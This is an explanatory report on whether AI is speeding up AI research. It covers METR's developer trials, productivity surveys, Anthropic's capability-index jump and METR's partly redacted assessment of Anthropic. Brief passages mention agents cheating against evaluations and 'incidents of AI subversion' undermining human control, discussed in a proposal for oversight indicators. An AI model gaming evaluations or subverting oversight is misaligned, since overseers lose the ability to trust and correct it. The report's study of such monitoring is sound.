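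In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism, using data OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. He estimates that the best models of September 2026 should have had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. The horizon was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI (1/133 as long) and about 9 minutes inside Google (1/177 as long).

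The gap is probably not quite that large. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from capabilities scores rather than measuring it on METR's tasks, and critics say some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But it is hard to attribute all of a 100-fold gap to these problems. Real work involves unclear requests and unwritten knowledge about a project, both of which test designers try to remove.

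AI systems are also mostly untested on long projects. Even a task that takes a working week, which is long for a benchmark, is much shorter than the 56 days the Olmo 3 team needed to carry out a recipe it already had. Cotra thinks this may matter less than it seems, because most large projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks. AI agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore be able to share out a project of any size. She doubts that this will work completely, because people on a team also rely on an understanding of the whole project that no task list contains. Splitting up a six-month project well enough to do without that understanding might itself take two months.

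Anthropic argues that AI research depends less on brilliant choices of problems than people imagine. It says that big ideas such as the transformer come years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which is the kind of work Claude does well. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal while people still choose the direction.

But somebody still has to turn each goal into something an agent can work towards. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in their field to shift from having ideas and carrying them out to designing evaluations that agents can improve against without cheating. METR tested almost exactly this skill in its November 2026 update by having models design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows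 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

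## How much faster AI makes researchers

An AI that cannot run a research project alone can still speed up human researchers. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's useful output. It is easy to confuse with how much code the person writes, how many tasks they finish, or how fast AI itself progresses.

Suppose a researcher who used to finish 10 tasks a month now writes eight times as much code with AI. If AI-written code is twice as long for the same job, that is enough for 40 tasks. Ten are tasks the researcher would have done anyway, and the other 30 were not worth doing by hand. If those 30 are worth a third as much on average as the first ten, the researcher's useful output has doubled. But the company still has the same number of chips, so if progress depends equally on labour and compute, doubling everyone's useful output makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast (the square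 root of 2).

Most studies count code or tasks, because those are the easiest to count. An intelligence explosion depends on the pace of progress.

### Trials with and without AI

The cleanest way to measure AI's effect on programmers is to decide at random when they may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

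The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't improve the result by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

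Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings, and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, so developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Several of these reasons would not apply to a new project, and the models tested are now old. Experienced developers also misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and this result is more lasting because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates.

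METR (2026) reported on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Some developers also ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to report the time they spent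 on each task.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. METR could assign each developer to work either always or never with AI, which would stop them from holding back tasks, but even fewer developers would then agree to take part.

### Speed and value

Researchers can estimate time savings without a trial by studying records of people's work with AI. METR (2026) analyzed transcripts from January 2026 and estimated that seven of its technical staff had done the tasks they gave to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they could have alone. The analyst treats these figures as a loose upper limit on uplift. Someone who does certain tasks ten times as fast probably doesn't create ten times as much value.

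METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April 2026. The two can differ when, for example, a researcher uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

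Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. The sample is also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

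### Developers outside AI companies

Company records cover many more people over a longer period, but without random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

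In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To estimate AI's share of this increase, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to roughly 1.5 times its earlier level.

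The rest of the increase happened for everyone at the same time, in early 2026. Better models could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI, so He and colleagues put AI's total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The true effect could be below 1.5 times. Two stricter methods give an average effect of 14% and 18% from starting to use AI, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

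The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. Checking the code was the harder problem, as the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced the lost human review. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, although that measure misses many kinds of defect.

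This company had unusually good conditions, including unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. The difference fits METR's finding that AI slowed work on mature projects.

More work remains between a pull request and a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at each stage from code to release for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Comparing people in the same year would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

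The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. Under the formula used earlier for labour and compute, with equal weights, that elasticity would limit the gain to 26% however much code AI wrote. The gains shrink further once software reaches the public. The supply of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined,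 but total use of new apps has not grown.

The gains in the table are averages of each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 50 to 100. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. Full-time AI researchers are probably more like the most active developers. On the other hand, research code can be useful without being released, since a script may only be needed to run one experiment. But somebody still has to interpret the result and choose the next experiment.

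### Inside Anthropic

Staff at AI companies often get new models before anyone else. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records are incomplete and programs generate some of the remaining code automatically.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had before coding agents arrived. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. The difference probably matters little, because output per engineer was flat until 2025.

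Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the code was also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and the company would have been unlikely to assign anyone to it for that long.

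In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value work they did only because they had AI. Anthropic still expects the true uplift to be "somewhat lower", because respondents may not have thought carefully and METR has shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

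METR had already found serious problems with an earlier and much smaller survey. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mainly because 16 employees had judged that it could not replace an entry-level researcher. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* listed several reasons why this was weak evidence:

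- The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50% that the model could replace such a researcher within three months. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero.
- The survey's introduction described it as one of Anthropic's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". This wording may have encouraged people to rate the model lower.
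- Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, which could have put pressure on them to change their minds. One of them never answered the question directly, but Anthropic originally counted that person as a no.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, since progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. METR recommended larger surveys with neutral wording and finer answer options, and direct measures such as how fast algorithms become more efficient.

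OpenAI's public code provides some evidence that does not depend on staff opinions. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of the days when a person contributed code, their changes would have taken more than 24 hours to produce without AI. The estimates may be wrong, and they measure speed rather than the value of the changes.

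### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to calculate uplift from Anthropic's eightfold figure. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with the coding, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Researchers also divide their time in whatever way produces the most progress. In the simplest model, uplift is

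U = M^s

where M is the increase in code and s is the share of time that used to go into coding. With an M of 8 and an s of 0.5, uplift is about 2.83.

This model assumes an elasticity of 1 between coding and other research work. Kwa then varies the elasticity and calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
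|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers shift their time away from coding. Producing eight times as much code then requires an extremely large speed-up in coding, which also frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend nearly all their time on coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. Uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases. The match is partly luck, because the eightfold increase happens to be near the point, about 7.4-fold, where the result is least sensitive to the elasticity.

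Kwa uses the table to argue that the elasticity at Anthropic is at least 0.5, since a lower value would mean that researchers spend hardly any time coding. That is hard to reconcile with the elasticity of 0.25 from Demirer and colleagues, which in Kwa's model would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up only 1.5% of researchers' time. The two elasticities describe somewhat different kinds of work, so they could both be right. But much of Anthropic's extra code may also have little value, which would undermine the calculation.

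Kwa's estimate of uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI-written code may also be longer. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and uplift falls to roughly 2. People also write code simply because it has become easy or fun. At METR, someone might redo a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result.

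Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, and help with work other than coding would raise it. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single number. If AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold, and Kwa's formula gives an uplift of 1.6. This objection is strong because nobody has published measurements of either factor at Anthropic, though the company could partly settle the matter with its own data.

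Kwa cites an estimate by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of AI progress is proportional to uplift to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stayed the same, an uplift of 2.83 would therefore make progress only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. A large uplift is thus compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress. Kwa could not check that statement because Anthropic had not published the method behind it.

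Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration from AI alone, but compute is growing too. In Kwa's example, compute grows eightfold over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. AI progress would be about five times as fast by the time Anthropic reached its threshold.

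## The pace of progress at AI companies

Another way to find out whether AI speeds up AI research is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. If they used to gain 15 points a year on some scale of ability and now gain 30, the company is progressing twice as fast, whatever its staff believe about their own productivity. This method requires a scale that works for models released years apart, and a way to distinguish a change of pace from one unusually good release.

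### Detecting a change of pace

A single benchmark covers too short a period, so a capabilities index combines easier and harder ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds one for mathematics using item response theory, a method that exam designers also use:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Its chance of success is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. Two models that never took the same test can be compared on this scale, as long as other models' results link the tests.

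Analysts plot the scores against release dates and fit a line. They look for a change of pace by letting the line bend at one date, the break point, and comparing the slopes before and after it. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a closer fit is weak evidence that the pace changed. Epoch AI instead tested how well eight curves predict scores left out of the fit. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models' scores, predicted the scores for the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

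On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two separate trend lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for all other models. These were Epoch's general capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

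This acceleration coincided with developers using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute on each answer. Progress can therefore speed up because people find a better technique, without AI doing any of the research. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing.

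The choice of scale also matters because a break-point analysis compares early progress with later progress at a higher level of ability, and a point near the top of the index may represent more or less progress than a point near the bottom. But if the score has risen in a straight line for years, that steady rate provides a basis for comparison. "Twice as fast" then means that models gained as many points in one year as they previously gained in two.

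### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published scores on its own version of Epoch's index, which combines public and internal benchmarks. The scores of the company's earlier models had risen along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above it. The size of the acceleration depended on where Anthropic put the break between the earlier and later trends.

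| Break point | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3× |

The later break leaves only two months of data after it, so Mythos Preview almost determines the second slope by itself.

Anthropic said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The people responsible told Anthropic in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the models available at the time. Anthropic did not publish the details, though it told outside reviewers more, and it conceded that this was the evidence it was least able to support in public.

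In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether a new trend had begun. Mythos Preview was a single data point, and Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Such an increase brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't repeat it with every model. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. But Ryan Greenblatt guessed that its training took about 10^27 calculations, which would be roughly in line with the industry's long-term growth in compute.

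Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored back on the earlier trend line. This is consistent with a one-off jump from a larger class of model. It is weak evidence about the feedback loop, because Mythos Preview can't have had much time to contribute to Opus 4.7. In April 2026, the scores fit both a temporary jump and a lasting acceleration, and results from later models were needed to tell which it was.

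### METR's assessment of Anthropic

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

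METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

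METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds about as much uncertainty as chance does.

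Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggest, in which case the scores overstate its later progress. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

Results from unreleased models make it less likely that Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still see a single jump, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that the internal models rule this out. Including them raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

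The data do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph under several assumptions. With Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models left out, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data well. The refit is informal, but it shows how few models there are to distinguish the two patterns.

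METR notes that an unusually slow baseline period could have led it to overestimate the acceleration. The baseline also includes the arrival of reasoning models, which Epoch AI found raised the pace across the industry. If Anthropic's progress was already speeding up during those 19 months, its pace just before October 2025 was faster than the average METR used for comparison.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

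A company can improve its models faster by training them with more compute, so METR checked Anthropic's records to see whether training compute had started to grow faster. If training compute triples every year both before and after the acceleration, for example, it adds the same number of points to the index each year, and the extra points must come from something else. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

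That leaves faster software progress, which could come from AI, but also from new staff, more compute for experiments or an unusually good idea. METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls the estimate substantially uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for only half of the increase, the figure is about 1.45.

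According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. Human researchers could have started the acceleration, and AI could then have accounted for a growing share of it.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The published case for crediting AI is therefore mainly indirect: the pace rose, training compute does not explain the increase, and employees say that AI helps them a great deal.

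According to the assessment, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers had seen "signs of life", however, which led them to think it might soon do so. The present acceleration thus comes from people working with AI, and the research is still far from fully automated.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. This bears on the dispute over whether scarce compute will limit what extra research labour can add, because a company with detailed records could see whether good ideas were going untested for lack of chips. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't use the finding to settle the dispute.

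### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

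Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible, since the evaluators saw far more evidence than their readers did and still settled on a figure close to the public estimate. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is some evidence that they didn't simply find what they were looking for. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only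 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August 2026, it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters for the company's safety policy, and METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

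### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra calculates their speedup in stages.

If training compute keeps growing at the same rate as before, any increase in the pace of AI progress has to come from better software. If software originally accounts for a share s of progress, it must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall pace. This is 3 times as fast if s is a half, and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

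If software progress depends equally on research labour and compute for experiments, and that compute is unaffected, research labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, each improvement takes more work, so Cotra raises her estimate of the uplift needed today to about 10, though she says it could be much too high or too low. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar uplift, about 12, from the company's internal models.

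This agreement is weaker than it looks, because estimates of the uplift needed to double the pace differ widely. Kwa's calculation for METR implied an uplift of about 3.5. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the uplift its staff were then reporting, or about 40. If progress is proportional to uplift raised to some power, that power is 0.55 using Kwa's figure and 0.19 using Anthropic's. The reported uplift of 12 would then make progress either 3.9 or 1.6 times as fast. A measured doubling lies between the two, so it is compatible with the staff reports but can't confirm them.

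The reports are also weak evidence. Anthropic's earlier figure of 4 came from an informal, optional poll on the messaging service Slack. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned even that number and asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. The same details would help readers judge the newer figure.

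### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had completed 26% of the company's internal AI research work in August with only high-level supervision from people, up from 1% five months earlier (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

A measure like this classifies work by how closely people have to supervise it, not by how much of the code AI writes. An engineer who checks every change may use AI for nearly all the code and still lead the work. Claude's 26% is therefore consistent with it already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May.

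The rise from 1% to 26% is very fast, but a cut-off can exaggerate a steady improvement. If many tasks need a person to step in twice, and a slightly better model makes both interventions unnecessary, all those tasks pass the cut-off together, although each one saves only a little human time. A cut-off can also understate progress when a model becomes much more useful on tasks that still need close supervision.

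The 26% alone also could not explain a doubling of progress. If AI did that share of a fixed workload without taking any human time, people could complete the whole workload 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from AI's help with the other 74%, or from work that the company would not otherwise have done.

### Statements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other leading companies have described similar ambitions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". Google reports that AI now generates half of its new code.

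These statements show that the companies are trying to automate their research, but they don't measure how fast that research is progressing. Google's figure covers the whole company, most of which does not develop AI models. OpenAI's figure for the growth of AI coding in its research compute is more specific, but it also measures an input to research rather than the results.

Figures for the whole industry can also give a false impression of acceleration. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic's share of it increased. An index that tracks the best model from any company can start rising faster in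 the same way when a company that is improving more quickly takes the lead.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

METR's assessment is good evidence that AI already speeds up AI development at one company. An intelligence explosion also requires each gain in speed to help bring about the next. Two straight lines with different slopes can't show this, because the graph would look the same if AI had raised the pace once and progress had then continued steadily.

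Cotra's argument about easy ideas complicates this. Suppose research labour used to double every year, which was just enough to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find. At twice that pace, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, so labour has to quadruple every year. Hiring still only doubles it, so the uplift from AI must also double every year. If the faster pace lasts, successive models are therefore probably giving researchers increasing help. This is already a feedback loop, but it only offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

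Progress can keep accelerating only if uplift grows even faster. On METR's graph, the recent trend is about 29 points a year. Another year at 29 points would suggest a lasting increase in speed, and a year at 45 would be much better evidence of compounding, as long as compute had not started growing faster. A fall back towards 15 would look more like one of Cunningham and colleagues' growth spurts, which stall after a while. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could be less than a year away depends on the acceleration compounding, and the data do not yet show that it does.

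Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, so even a large improvement may soon add few points to the index. Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If the curve flattens, progress may have slowed, or the tests may have become too easy.

### Indicators for tracking automation

Because no single measure is reliable, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed in March 2026 that companies and outside groups track a set of indicators. Some measure how much of the research AI does, and others compare progress in safety with progress in capabilities. A third kind measures whether people still understand and control the work. These address what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight AI research needs and what it gets.

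| Indicator | What it could reveal | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Whether a company can maintain progress with fewer people | Companies, outside groups |
| Distribution of compute | How much goes to each kind of work | Companies, governments, outside groups |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to compute | Companies, governments |
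| How researchers spend their time | Whether people are moving from doing the work to checking it | Companies, using outside tools |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much important judgement people have handed over | Companies, governments, outside surveys |
| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems may do inside the company | Companies |
| Incidents of AI subversion | How often AI systems undermine human control | Companies, governments |

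The paper also recommends staff surveys, tests of AI on research tasks, trials that compare people with AI, and reviews of how well past oversight worked. The trials and reviews would take the most effort. Headcount and the distribution of compute are easier to measure, and outsiders can estimate both from public sources.

The indicators are more useful in combination. If researchers spent less time coding while headcount and output stayed the same, AI might have taken over the coding, or the company might have changed its priorities. If compute also shifted towards AI agents at the same time, the first explanation would be more likely. In the paper's own example, which concerns oversight, AI is making more of the high-stakes decisions while people are finding more defects in its work, and the two trends together are more worrying than either alone.

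Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these numbers secret, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. METR's assessment shows why this may be necessary. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

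## Whether science and other abilities would rise too

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast covers only well-specified tasks. The scenario requires broader improvement, in which AI that gets better at designing AI also gets better at the rest of science. In such a joint rise, many abilities would improve at about the same time because they share causes.

### Three routes to a joint rise

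AI research uses many of the same skills as other sciences. To improve a training method, an AI has to form a hypothesis, plan an experiment that could prove it wrong, write code, do some mathematics and interpret a noisy result. A molecular biologist does most of these things too. A model that learns to drop a failing approach in AI research may also do so in biology.

Better training methods could also raise abilities outside AI research. If automated researchers find an architecture that needs half the compute, the company can use it to teach a model anything from law to chemistry. But a better way of rewarding answers that a program can check would help mainly in fields where such checks are possible.

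Scientific advances can also help improve AI. A model good at physics and engineering could help design better chips and power supplies, which would give AI companies more compute.

### Arguments about general ability

In 2022, Victoria Krakovna and other AI safety researchers set out an argument about how AI abilities might spread to new fields. Its basic claim is that some AI system will do well in many fields it wasn't specifically trained for. They add two optional claims, that abilities in different fields may all generalise at the same time and that this may happen suddenly.

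A sudden transition could come from a jump in just one skill. Krakovna and co-authors describe a system whose other skills improve steadily while one weak skill holds it back in many fields. Suppose a research project has five steps that all have to go right. If an AI gets each of four steps right 95% of the time and the fifth only 10% of the time, it completes about 8% of projects. If it gets the fifth step right 90% of the time, it completes 73%, in every field whose projects need the same five steps. Memory might be such a skill, since a model that can store what it learns could keep building on its own work.

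In a 2022 list of dangers published by MIRI, Yudkowsky expects gains across fields because he thinks a fairly simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work at all. Wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions in any field, so training that corrects them pushes a model towards the same general methods of reasoning. He also expects the gains to be fast, and Krakovna and co-authors summarise his view as predicting highly correlated gains. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives people as an example of such general ability. Human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution never selected for either.

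Specialists disagree about this. In 2022, correlated gains and the simple core were among the points on Yudkowsky's list that most divided Google DeepMind's alignment team, according to *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The human example is also weaker than it first appears. General ability makes a new field easier to learn, but a learner still needs information and practice in that field. An astrophysicist who has never studied medicine, for example, can't diagnose patients.

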